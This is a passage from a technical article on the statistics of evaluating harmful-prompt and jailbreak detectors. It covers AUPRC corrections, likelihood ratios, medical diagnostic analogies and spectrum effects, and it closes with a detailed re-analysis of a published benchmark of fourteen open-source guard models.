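| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
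| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Precision gain stays at 0.98 to the left of the first point, because a random sample of the prompts scoring above 0.9 has the same expected precision as all of those prompts. The area under the whole curve is 0.96.

None of the three corrections removes the effect of prevalence. If the same detector kept its recall and FPR at every threshold on a test set with 50% prevalence, the results would be:

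| Measure | π = 10% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| AUPRC/π | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Rescaled AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The detector separates harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both columns, but the rescaled AUPRC goes up while the ratio and the gain area go down.

The ratio is misleading mainly because its maximum is 1/π, where π is the prevalence. A perfect detector has a ratio of 100 at 1% prevalence but only 1.11 at 90%. The HateBERT classifier, with a ratio of 1.3 at the lower baseline, would appear to beat the perfect detector at 90% prevalence. When harm is very rare, a classifier can also have a high ratio but low precision.

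The rescaled AUPRC still depends on prevalence. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers of fixed quality at prevalences of 1%, 10% and 50%. They tried subtracting the baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling, but every result still changed with prevalence. The size of the change depends on the shape of the classifier's curve, so no simple correction works for all classifiers.

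Boyd and colleagues have two other objections to measuring from the random baseline: the lowest possible score varies with prevalence, and a negative area seems odd. They propose measuring from the minimum AUPRC instead, so that a backwards ranking always gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. This is less convenient for checking a detector against chance, because a random ranking would get 0.05 at 10% prevalence, 0.28 at 50% and 0.61 at 90%. Their version does not remove the effect of prevalence either. In one of their experiments, a model scored 0.785 on a balanced test set and 0.316 on the original one, which had 24 negatives for each positive.

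The precision-recall-gain curve has a different weakness, which is that recall gain depends on prevalence, although precision gain does not. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, showed that precision gain equals 1 − FPR/recall. At 10% prevalence, catching only 40% of the harmful prompts gives a recall gain of 0.83, which makes modest recall look high. At 50% prevalence, the same recall has a negative gain and drops off the plot, so an operator who only has time to review the highest-scoring prompts would lose the part of the curve that matters most to them.

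The rescaled AUPRC is probably the easiest to interpret when checking a classifier against chance on one test set, provided the raw AUPRC and the prevalence appear next to it. None of these corrections makes AUPRCs from different datasets comparable.

### AUROC or AUPRC

Foo and Khoo use the AUPRC because harmful examples are rare. This is a common reason, but researchers disagree about whether it is a good one.

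Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots are deceptive on imbalanced data. They simulated a classifier that catches half of 1,000 positives at an FPR of 0.16. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms and has a precision of 0.76, but with 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 and its precision falls to 0.24. The point on the ROC plot is the same in both cases, so a reader could easily think the classifier is equally useful in both.

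Saito and Rehmsmeier then tested five programs that search for microRNA genes on a set of 111 genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and the highest AUPRC, 0.106. The baseline is 0.008, so RNAmicro's AUPRC is more than six times the chance level, although they describe the precision of every program except MiRFinder as close to random. RNAmicro's precision is low mainly because the genes are so rare.

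These results show that a classifier can have a high AUROC even when most of its flags are wrong, but not that imbalance inflates the AUROC. Richardson and colleagues make this point in their reply, noting that recall and FPR don't depend on prevalence and that anyone who knows both can calculate precision at any prevalence. They suggest that users who care mostly about the highest scores use the area under only the first part of the ROC curve, such as the part with an FPR below 0.1.

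They defend the AUROC on the assumption that the added negatives resemble the existing ones. In an experiment on antibody data, they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring negative example. The AUROC rose toward 1, while the AUPRC stayed the same. Padding a safety test set with obviously harmless prompts would have a similar effect.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attack the general claim that the AUPRC is better when positives are rare. They found 424 papers that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Their first theorem puts the two areas in a similar form. Set the threshold t to the score of each harmful example in turn and average over the results:

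AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all examples scoring above t]

The AUPRC divides each FPR by the share of examples the detector flags. That share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count much more than those further down.

Their second theorem is about correcting a single mistake, where a harmless example is ranked just above a harmful one. Swapping the two always raises the AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPRC more when the scores are higher. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, any such swap adds about 0.00001 to the AUROC. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 adds 0.005 to the average precision, while swapping ranks 500 and 501 to move up the 90th harmful prompt adds less than 0.000004.

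The third theorem concerns fairness between two groups, one with a much lower rate of positives than the other. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the group with the lower rate, then as positives in that group become extremely rare, the correction that raises the AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two examples from the other group. A developer who chooses between detectors by AUPRC could therefore favor improvements for, say, the language in which harmful prompts are most common.

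McDermott and colleagues support this with simulations of groups with 5% and 1% positives. Optimizing for the AUPRC widened the gap between the groups, and in one version it made the ranking worse for the group with fewer positives. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences and clearer where the prevalences differed more. The theorem shows that the bias can happen, but it relies on what they acknowledge is a strong assumption, that the probabilities are accurate, so it doesn't establish that the bias happens with every detector.

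Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly worry about what readers conclude from a score, while McDermott and colleagues mainly worry about which model a developer selects. The choice of metric does affect selection. When Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 tasks, the model with the highest AUROC was not the one with the highest AUPRC in 29% of the tasks. Sampling noise also matters. In *Resolving power* (2023), Beam ran simulations with 10,000 examples and found that the AUROC was usually better at telling models of similar quality apart. The AUPRC was better only for excellent models (AUROC of 0.95) at prevalences of 20% or less.

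Reporting AUROC and AUPRC together, with the baseline drawn on the precision-recall plot, addresses most of both concerns. The precision-recall curve shows how many flags are correct at the test set's prevalence, and the baseline shows how much of that precision is due to prevalence alone. AUROC weights mistakes equally throughout the ranking, so a detector that improves only among its highest scores will raise AUPRC a lot and AUROC a little. McDermott and colleagues' advice is about which metric should decide between models, and they do not object to publishing both. An overall AUROC can still hide a group for which the detector works badly, so a developer with fairness concerns also needs the AUROC for each group.

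## Using likelihood ratios to measure what a flag tells you

Precision, F1 and AUPRC all mix a detector's ability with the prevalence of the test set. Likelihood ratios separate the two by measuring how much a verdict should change the odds that a prompt is harmful. A classifier that returns verdicts has one ratio for a flag and one for the absence of a flag:

LR+ = TPR / FPR

LR− = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

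The detector from the first section, with a recall (TPR) of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, has an LR+ of 8, because it flags harmful prompts eight times as often as harmless ones. Its LR− is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22.

The link to the odds comes from Bayes' theorem. Among flagged prompts, the probabilities of harmful and harmless are

P(harmful, given a flag) = π × TPR / P(flag)

P(harmless, given a flag) = (1 − π) × FPR / P(flag)

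Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(flag) and leaves

posterior odds = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR = prior odds × LR+

By the same steps, the odds for an unflagged prompt are the prior odds × LR−. In the first section's test set, the prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1/9. A flag multiplies them by 8, giving 8/9. This matches the 80 true positives and 90 false positives, which give a precision of 0.47. Without a flag, the odds fall to 0.025, which matches the 20 missed prompts and 810 correctly passed ones.

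A program that flags at random with probability p has an LR+ of p/p and an LR− of (1 − p)/(1 − p). Both are 1 at any prevalence. A classifier that always flags also has an LR+ of 1, but its LR− is 0/0 because it leaves nothing unflagged. A classifier that never flags has an LR− of 1 and an undefined LR+. A classifier with an LR+ of 1 therefore flags no better than chance, however high its precision is. For example, the logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested on AgentDojo had a precision of 0.85 but an LR+ of 1.00.

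Youden's J is positive exactly when LR+ is above 1, so either one shows whether a detector beats chance. The likelihood ratios also show how much each verdict changes the odds that a prompt is harmful, and the size of the change can differ a lot between the two verdicts. A detector that flags 99% of harmful prompts and 96% of harmless ones has an LR+ of only 1.03, so a flag barely raises the odds. Its LR− is 0.25, so the few prompts it lets through are much less likely than average to be harmful.

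### Cut-offs from medical diagnosis

Medicine has used this kind of reasoning for decades. O'Connor and Sox (1991), in *Bayesian Reasoning in Medicine*, trace the work of the physician Lee Lusted from an influential article that he and Ledley published in *Science* in 1959. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, teach likelihood ratios with a lung scan for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The scan has four possible results, and each has its own ratio:

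| Scan result | Patients with embolism (251) | Patients without (630) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 102 | 14 | 18.3 |
| Intermediate | 105 | 217 | 1.2 |
| Low probability | 39 | 273 | 0.36 |
| Normal or nearly normal | 5 | 126 | 0.10 |

They also offer a rough guide to the size of a ratio:

| LR+ | LR− | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Below 0.1 | Large, often conclusive |
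| 5 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Moderate |
| 2 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Small, sometimes important |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | Small, rarely important |

Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, likewise treat ratios above 10 and below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. These thresholds are conventions, and some researchers use looser ones. *Clinical classification in low back pain* counts a finding as useful if its LR+ is above 2 or its LR− is below 0.5. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* applies bands like those in the table to an AI system with a recall of 0.79 and an FPR of 0.205. It rates the resulting LR+ of 3.85 as weak to moderate evidence, too little for a diagnosis.

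The medical cut-offs suit patients whom a doctor already suspects of having the disease. In the lung-scan example, a high-probability scan would raise one patient's probability of disease from 20% to 82% and the other's from 70% to 97%. An LR+ of 10 raises a prior of 20% to 71%, but a prior of 0.1% only to 1%. A "large" ratio may therefore not be enough for a guard model that screens mostly harmless traffic.

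Doctors also run tests in sequence, using the posterior odds from one test as the prior odds for the next. An operator could do the same with two guard models. If each has an LR+ of 8, two flags multiply the odds by 64, provided the models' verdicts are independent both among harmful prompts and among harmless ones. If the second model repeats the first one's verdicts, the combined ratio is still 8. Jaeschke and colleagues warn against multiplying the ratios of closely related tests for this reason, and guard models with similar training data are likely to be closely related.

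### Recovering the ratio from a paper

Likelihood ratios seem to be rare in safety papers, although many publish the figures needed to calculate them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a study of programs that judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, reports accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and FPR. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the false-positive and false-negative rates of such a program with 95% confidence intervals. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which describes a guardrail against jailbreaks, defines recall and FPR as separate metrics. Others make the calculation harder. *JailDAM* (2025), for example, evaluates jailbreak detection by AUROC and AUPRC.

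| What the paper gives | How to get LR+ |
|---|---|
| Recall and FPR | Recall / FPR |
| False-negative rate (FNR) and FPR | (1 − FNR) / FPR |
| Precision P and prevalence π | [P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − π) / π] |
| F1, recall R and prevalence | First calculate P = F1 × R / (2R − F1), then use the row above |
| AUROC or AUPRC alone | Not possible |

The formula with precision is Bayes' theorem rearranged. Precision gives the posterior odds, and dividing them by the prior odds leaves LR+. It shows how little precision means without the prevalence. Suppose two papers describe the following detectors, each on its own test set of 1,000 prompts:

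| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful / harmless prompts | 800 / 200 | 100 / 900 |
| True positives | 480 | 60 |
| False positives | 120 | 15 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| FPR | 0.60 | 0.017 |
| LR+ | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 4 × 9 = 36 |
| LR− | 1 | 0.41 |

The two detectors have identical precision, recall and F1, but detector A is at chance, while a flag from detector B multiplies the odds of harm by 36. A reader who knows the class counts can calculate LR+ from precision without knowing the FPR, then get the FPR by dividing recall by LR+.

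The same formula gives an LR+ of 1.08 for the Llama 2 labeler that Foo and Khoo dropped, based on the published precision (0.730) and prevalence (0.715).

Rounding matters when precision is close to 1. On a balanced test set, a published precision of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which gives an LR+ between 66 and 199. The precision must also be for the harmful class and come from a single test set, because an average over several datasets has no single prevalence to go with it. LR+ is undefined on a test set with only harmful prompts, because there is no FPR.

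Some papers report recall at a fixed FPR. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an FPR of 0.01, where most of the baseline detectors have very low recall, often close to zero. At that FPR, LR+ is 100 times the recall, so it cannot exceed 100. Random flagging would have a recall of 0.01, so a detector that catches fewer than 1% of attacks at that FPR does worse than chance.

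### Slopes on the ROC curve

On an ROC plot, LR+ is the slope of the line from the bottom-left corner to the operating point, and LR− is the slope of the line from that point to the top-right corner. A trivial classifier lies on the diagonal, where both slopes are 1.

Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, distinguish these slopes from the slope of the curve. The slope of the tangent at a point is the ratio for one exact score, and the slope of a line between two points on the curve is the ratio for the range of scores between them. They note that some authors have repeatedly mistaken the tangent's slope for LR+. In their example, a blood-sugar test for diabetes with a cut-off of 98 mg/dL has a recall of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05. The LR+ for everyone at or above the cut-off is therefore 12, but the ratio for a reading of exactly 98 is only 2.68,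 because the group above the cut-off includes much higher readings, which have much higher ratios.

Applied to the detector from the first section, the slopes are:

| Threshold | LR+ | LR− | Ratio for prompts scoring between this threshold and the next higher one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.61 | 40 (all scores from 0.9 up) |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.08 |

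LR+ ranges from 40 down to 1 on the same 1,000 prompts, depending on the threshold, so a ratio means little without its threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector flags a prompt that scores 0.3. The flag alone is weak evidence of harm, with an LR+ of 2.4, but the score is evidence against harm, because scores between 0.2 and 0.5 have a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

The lung scan has the same problem. If only a high-probability result counts as positive, the scan has an LR+ of 18.3 and detects 41% of embolisms. If everything except a normal result counts as positive, it detects 98%, but LR+ falls to 1.23, and low-probability scans count as positive even though they are evidence against an embolism. Jaeschke and colleagues therefore recommend a separate ratio for each result. A developer whose detector returns scores could publish a ratio for each range of scores, as long as each range contains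 enough examples.

### The diagnostic odds ratio

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) combines both ratios in one number:

DOR = LR+ / LR− = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

The diagnostic odds ratio for the first section's detector at a threshold of 0.5 is 8/0.22, or about 36. The ratio is 1 at chance and does not depend directly on prevalence. Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (*The diagnostic odds ratio*, 2003) recommend it as a single measure for comparing tests when the balance between misses and false alarms is not immediately important.

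Its weakness is that very different detectors can have the same DOR. A detector with a recall of 0.27 and an FPR of 0.01 also has a DOR of about 36, but it misses 73% of harmful prompts instead of 20%. Glas and colleagues use data on scans for the spread of ovarian cancer, in which MRI had a DOR of 77 and ultrasound had 31. MRI had the higher DOR because it missed far fewer cases, but a positive ultrasound was stronger evidence, with an LR+ of 10 against 4.8 for MRI. Ranking by LR+ may be more relevant for a filter that blocks every flagged prompt.

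A DOR can also make a test look better than it is. *Standalone 29-MHz micro-ultrasound for classifying clinically significant prostate cancer* pools several studies and finds a DOR of 3.95, with an LR+ of 1.45 and an LR− of 0.37. If the prior probability of significant cancer is 25%, a positive result raises it only to about 33%, and a negative result lowers it to about 11%.

If the DOR is the same at every threshold, it determines the AUROC. Glas and colleagues calculated that a DOR of 13 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85, and a DOR of 24 to 0.90. But a real detector's DOR often varies with the threshold. The first section's detector has a DOR of 66 at a threshold of 0.9 and 28.5 at 0.2, so converting its AUROC to a DOR would be misleading.

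### A high ratio with almost no recall

A detector that catches 1% of harmful prompts and flags 0.01% of harmless ones has an LR+ of 100. A flag is strong evidence that a prompt is harmful, but the detector misses 990 of every 1,000 harmful prompts. Its LR− is 0.99, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a prompt is harmless. Recall, which is 1% here, shows the misses more directly and should be reported with any published LR+.

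In the lung-scan data, only 28% of patients had a high-probability or normal result. The other results changed the odds much less, so Jaeschke and colleagues consider the scan of limited use despite its LR+ of 18.3.

### Spectrum effects

The recall and FPR of a test depend on which sick people and which healthy people take it. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) examined it in 366 adults who had a urine dipstick test for infection. According to the results cited by Jaeschke and colleagues, a negative dipstick had an LR− of about 0.2 in patients with clear symptoms, but above 0.5 in those with a low probability of infection. A negative result therefore did little to rule out infection in the second group.

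LR+ can vary just as much. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites an exercise test for heart disease with an LR+ of 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower. The paper explains that tests make most of their errors on people close to the line between sick and healthy, so a test looks better in a sample with few such people. In the paper's simulations, likelihood ratios changed tenfold as the population moved relative to that line.

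Their worked example compares two studies of an invented infection test. In the first, the sick patients come from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and the healthy ones from its orthopedic clinic. Recall and specificity are both 97%, for an LR+ of 32. In the second, on the general population, they are 72% and 92%, for an LR+ of 9. At a prevalence of 10%, 78% of positive results would be correct based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's. Many safety test sets are put together like the first study, and taking harmful prompts from a jailbreak collection and harmless ones from school homework would create a similar gap.

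Hard negatives, harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, move LR+ toward 1. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 and flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 20% of hard negatives. Its LR+ is 80 on a test set whose harmless prompts are all ordinary and 4 on one where they are all hard negatives. Tehabsim and colleagues allow for such differences by measuring false alarms on both a curated set of harmless prompts and prompts from real users.

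Likelihood ratios are therefore independent of prevalence only if the kinds of harmful and harmless examples stay the same. The chance level for LR+ is 1 on any mix of examples, because a classifier that ignores its input flags easy and hard prompts at the same rate.

### Few false positives

LR+ is harder to estimate precisely for a better detector, because its denominator is the FPR, which has to be estimated from fewer false positives. Deeks and Altman give an example in which a history of heavy smoking is the test for obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 had smoked heavily, compared with 2 of 144 without it. The LR+ is 20.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 82.8. One more heavy smoker in the group without the disease would have lowered the ratio to 13.6, and one fewer would have raised it to 40.9.

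The interval comes from the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

SE(ln LR+) = √[1/TP − 1/(TP + FN) + 1/FP − 1/(FP + TN)]

The lower limit is LR+ divided by e^(1.96 × SE), and the upper limit is LR+ multiplied by the same factor. With only two false positives, the term 1/FP is 0.5 and outweighs the other terms in the SE formula. The first section's detector has 90 false positives, so the interval around its LR+ of 8 is much narrower, from 6.4 to 10.0.

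LR+ is infinite when a detector has no false positives. Glas and colleagues describe a common workaround for the DOR, which is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, and one can do the same for LR+. If a detector catches 80 of 100 harmful prompts and flags none of 50 harmless ones, the adjusted LR+ is 81. If it flags none of 900 harmless prompts instead, the adjusted LR+ is 1,436. With no false positives, the adjusted ratio depends mostly on how many harmless prompts the developers tested.

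## A worked check of a published benchmark of fourteen guard models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, ranks fourteen guard models by recall on 79,331 samples. Qwen Guard, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, comes first with a recall of 0.840. The paper gives the class counts and each model's precision, recall and F1, which is enough to compare every model with a classifier that ignores its input.

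### Where the samples came from

Harsh and colleagues combined four public datasets and kept the samples that fit eight kinds of harm, such as violence, threats and self-harm:

| Source | Safe | Unsafe | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 | Automatic toxicity score above 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 | Human annotators |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 | All unsafe by design |
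| HarmBench | 0 | 103 | All unsafe by design |
| Total | 35,938 | 43,393 | |

The prevalence is 54.7% (43,393 of 79,331), which reflects how researchers built the datasets. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 25,000 web sentences from each of four toxicity ranges, oversampling toxic text because it is fairly rare online.

Every safe sample comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The false-positive rates therefore apply only to web text and cannot show how often a guard would block an ordinary question to a chatbot. A program that used only each sample's source, flagging everything from the other three datasets, would have perfect precision and 27% recall.

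BeaverTails includes safe content, although Harsh and colleagues say that the other three datasets, including BeaverTails, contain only harmful content by design. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge pairs of questions and answers, and 42.7% of the pairs in the smaller of their two releases were safe. Keeping some of those would have given the benchmark a second source of safe samples. Because the annotators judged each pair as a whole, while Harsh and colleagues say their benchmark evaluates only prompts, a harmless question with a harmful answer could count as an unsafe prompt.

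RealToxicityPrompts has a similar problem. Gehman and colleagues split each sentence in half and scored both halves with Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. They found that toxicity was usually confined to one half. Harsh and colleagues average the two scores for each of seven kinds of toxicity and label the sample unsafe if the highest average exceeds 0.5. If the first half scores 0.10 and the second 0.95 for the same kind, the average is 0.525 and the sample is labeled unsafe. If the halves score 0.90 and 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the sample is labeled safe, provided no other kind averages above 0.5. A guard that read only the first halves and judged them sensibly would be marked wrong on both samples. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

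### Always-flag against the fourteen models

At a prevalence of 54.7%, the always-flag classifier has an F1 of 2 × 0.547/1.547, or 0.707. The first three columns of numbers below are from the paper. The FPR and the likelihood ratios follow from them and the class counts:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | FPR | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.707 | 1.00 | 1.0 | undefined |
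| Qwen Guard | 0.840 | 0.688 | 0.756 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard | 0.738 | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| MD-Judge | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.31 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.688 | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.42 |
| DynaGuard | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 0.44 |
| DuoGuard | 0.636 | 0.761 | 0.693 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 0.48 |
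| EthicalEye | 0.603 | 0.671 | 0.635 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| PoliteGuard | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.578 | 0.54 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.511 | 0.740 | 0.604 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 0.62 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.455 | 0.822 | 0.586 | 0.12 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard | 0.333 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.249 | 0.807 | 0.380 | 0.07 | 3.5 | 0.81 |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.158 | 0.654 | 0.254 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.94 |

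GuardReasoner's ratios are approximate. Harsh and colleagues excluded outputs that they counted as errors, which seems to have changed its prevalence slightly.

Always-flag would rank first on recall, and its F1 is higher than that of eight of the fourteen models. Those eight are still better than chance on these figures, because each has an LR+ above 1. The prior odds are 0.547/0.453, or 1.21, so the published precision gives these ratios:

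ShieldGemma: (0.822/0.178) / 1.21 = 3.8

Qwen Guard: (0.688/0.312) / 1.21 = 1.8

PoliteGuard: (0.569/0.431) / 1.21 = 1.1

A flag from ShieldGemma, in eleventh place, is about twice as strong as evidence as a flag from Qwen Guard. ShieldGemma's F1 is low because it misses more than half of the unsafe samples. DuoGuard also has a lower F1 than always-flag, yet its balanced accuracy of 0.698 is slightly higher than Qwen Guard's 0.689. (The paper calls this column "ROC-AUC", but for every model the value is the average of recall and specificity, which is the AUROC of a single yes-or-no verdict.)

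PoliteGuard is the model closest to a trivial classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 0.525 and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.05. It flags 56.4% of all samples, so a program that flagged the same number at random would have a recall of 0.564, only 2.3 points below PoliteGuard's. With this many samples the difference from chance is real, but it has little practical value. PoliteGuard still ranks ninth by recall, above ShieldGemma.

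PoliteGuard is close to degenerate on this test because Intel built it to classify politeness. According to the description of Intel's *Polite Guard*, the model sorts text into four levels of politeness, and Intel trained it on synthetic customer-service conversations. Harsh and colleagues counted "impolite" as unsafe. The model flags 84% of harassment and 54% of safe samples, but only 40% of violent content. Intel reports 92% accuracy on politeness itself, so the poor result here doesn't make it a bad politeness classifier.

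MetaHateBERT has nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.529. Its LR+ of 1.6 looks better than PoliteGuard's because the model flags few samples, but it misses 84% of the unsafe ones.

RealToxicityPrompts is the only source with both classes. Its prevalence is 46.8%, so always-flag has an F1 of 0.637. MD-Judge (0.628) and DynaGuard (just under 0.637) score lower, although both beat always-flag on the full benchmark. EthicalEye beats always-flag on RealToxicityPrompts, with an F1 of 0.674, but falls below it on the full benchmark, and its recall on BeaverTails is only 31%.

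### Qwen Guard's middle answer

Qwen Guard owes its first place to a labeling decision. Harsh and colleagues count its middle answer, "controversial", as unsafe. They also report the other choice, which drops its recall to 0.468 and would put it tenth, one place below GuardReasoner. The two sets of results are enough to work out a separate likelihood ratio for each answer:

| Qwen Guard's answer | Share of unsafe samples | Share of safe samples | Likelihood ratio |
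|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 46.8% | 6.9% | 6.8 |
| Controversial | 37.2% | 39.1% | 0.95 |
| Safe | 16.0% | 54.0% | 0.30 |

An "unsafe" answer from Qwen Guard is stronger evidence that a sample is unsafe than a flag from any other model in the benchmark. A "controversial" answer barely changes the odds that a sample is unsafe, because Qwen Guard gives that answer to safe and unsafe samples at nearly the same rate. Counting "controversial" answers as unsafe catches about 16,150 more unsafe samples and adds about 14,050 false alarms.

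Under the stricter reading, the model's F1 is 0.613, below always-flag, but its LR+ rises from 1.8 to 6.8. The looser reading therefore scores better on F1 and the stricter one on LR+. Harsh and colleagues defend the looser reading by arguing that catching more harm outweighs the extra false alarms, which is an argument about how much each kind of error matters.

### Moving the cut-off for "unsafe"

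Harsh and colleagues also varied the toxicity score above which a RealToxicityPrompts sample counts as unsafe. The models' outputs stay the same throughout, and only the labels change:

| Label cut-off | Unsafe share | Always-flag F1 | Models above it | ShieldGemma LR+ | Qwen Guard LR+ | EthicalEye LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 0.95 | 0 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | 0.88 | 0 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
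| 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.71 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | 0.49 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.39 | 11 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

No model beats always-flag on F1 at a cut-off of 0.3, but eleven do at 0.7. Much of this difference comes from prevalence. If ShieldGemma kept its recall and FPR from the 0.5 cut-off, its F1 at a prevalence of 24.4% would be 0.50, compared with 0.39 for always-flag.

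A change in prevalence alone would not change the likelihood ratios, so the last three columns show that the cut-off also changes what the two classes contain. At a cut-off of 0.3, the safe class is the 7,479 least toxic samples, and ShieldGemma flags about 4% of them. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 expands the safe class to 59,959 samples, many of them fairly toxic, and ShieldGemma flags about 20% of them.

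The makeup of the unsafe class also changes. The 11,810 samples from the other three datasets are unsafe at every cut-off, and they make up 16% of the class at 0.3 and 61% at 0.7. EthicalEye detects rude language well but misses most of the BeaverTails samples, so its LR+ falls from 5.7 to 1.0, which is no better than chance.

Harsh and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable because Qwen Guard has the highest recall at every cut-off. On F1, however, it falls from first place at a cut-off of 0.3 to tenth at 0.7. They also justify the 0.5 cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their results F1 is highest at 0.4 for all five top models. Even if F1 did peak at 0.5, that would be a weak reason to choose it. The cut-off defines which samples are harmful, so the labels used to score the models would depend partly on the models' own scores.

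### A conflict between the tables and the plotted counts

The paper also plots a confusion matrix for each model, with each cell shown as a percentage of all samples. The unsafe row agrees with the published recall for all fourteen models, but the safe row disagrees with the tables for every model except Qwen Guard.

PoliteGuard's matrix has 16.6% true negatives, 28.7% false positives, 22.6% false negatives and 32.2% true positives. Its accuracy is therefore 16.6 + 32.2, or 48.8%, while the table gives 53.1%. The mismatch changes the verdict:

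| | From the tables | From the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| PoliteGuard's LR+ | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| MetaHateBERT's LR+ | 1.57 | 0.61 |
| ShieldGemma's LR+ | 3.82 | 1.76 |
| Qwen Guard's LR+ | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| Models above always-flag on F1 | 6 | 3 |

If the matrices were right, PoliteGuard and MetaHateBERT would be worse than chance, and ShieldGemma's advantage over Qwen Guard would disappear.

The results for the five cut-offs can help decide between the main table and the confusion matrix. Since the models' outputs never change, each model must flag the same number of samples at every cut-off, which equals recall × unsafe samples / precision. For ShieldGemma, this gives between 23,999 and 24,045 samples at all five cut-offs, or about 30.3% of the benchmark. Its confusion matrix shows about 29,000 flagged samples, or 36.6%. The precision and recall on RealToxicityPrompts alone also give ShieldGemma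 an FPR of 0.119, the same as in the main table.

The tables are therefore more likely to be right, so this section uses them for its calculations. They could still share an error from an earlier step, and finding it would require checking the individual verdicts.

### What a missed prompt costs

Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider missed harm a greater risk than a false alarm. They argue that high precision cannot make up for low recall, such as 25%. This priority is reasonable for some uses, because a user who gets help harming themselves may suffer far more than one who has to rephrase a harmless question.

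But ranking by recall gives false alarms no weight. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven benchmarks with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92.3% of the harmful items and 84.8% of the harmless ones. It came last of the five ranked models on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, but would have come second on recall, 0.2 points behind the leader.

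The belief that misses are worse can instead go into the calculation as a number. Let λ be the cost of a miss, with a false alarm costing 1. Hu uses this formula for the average cost per item:

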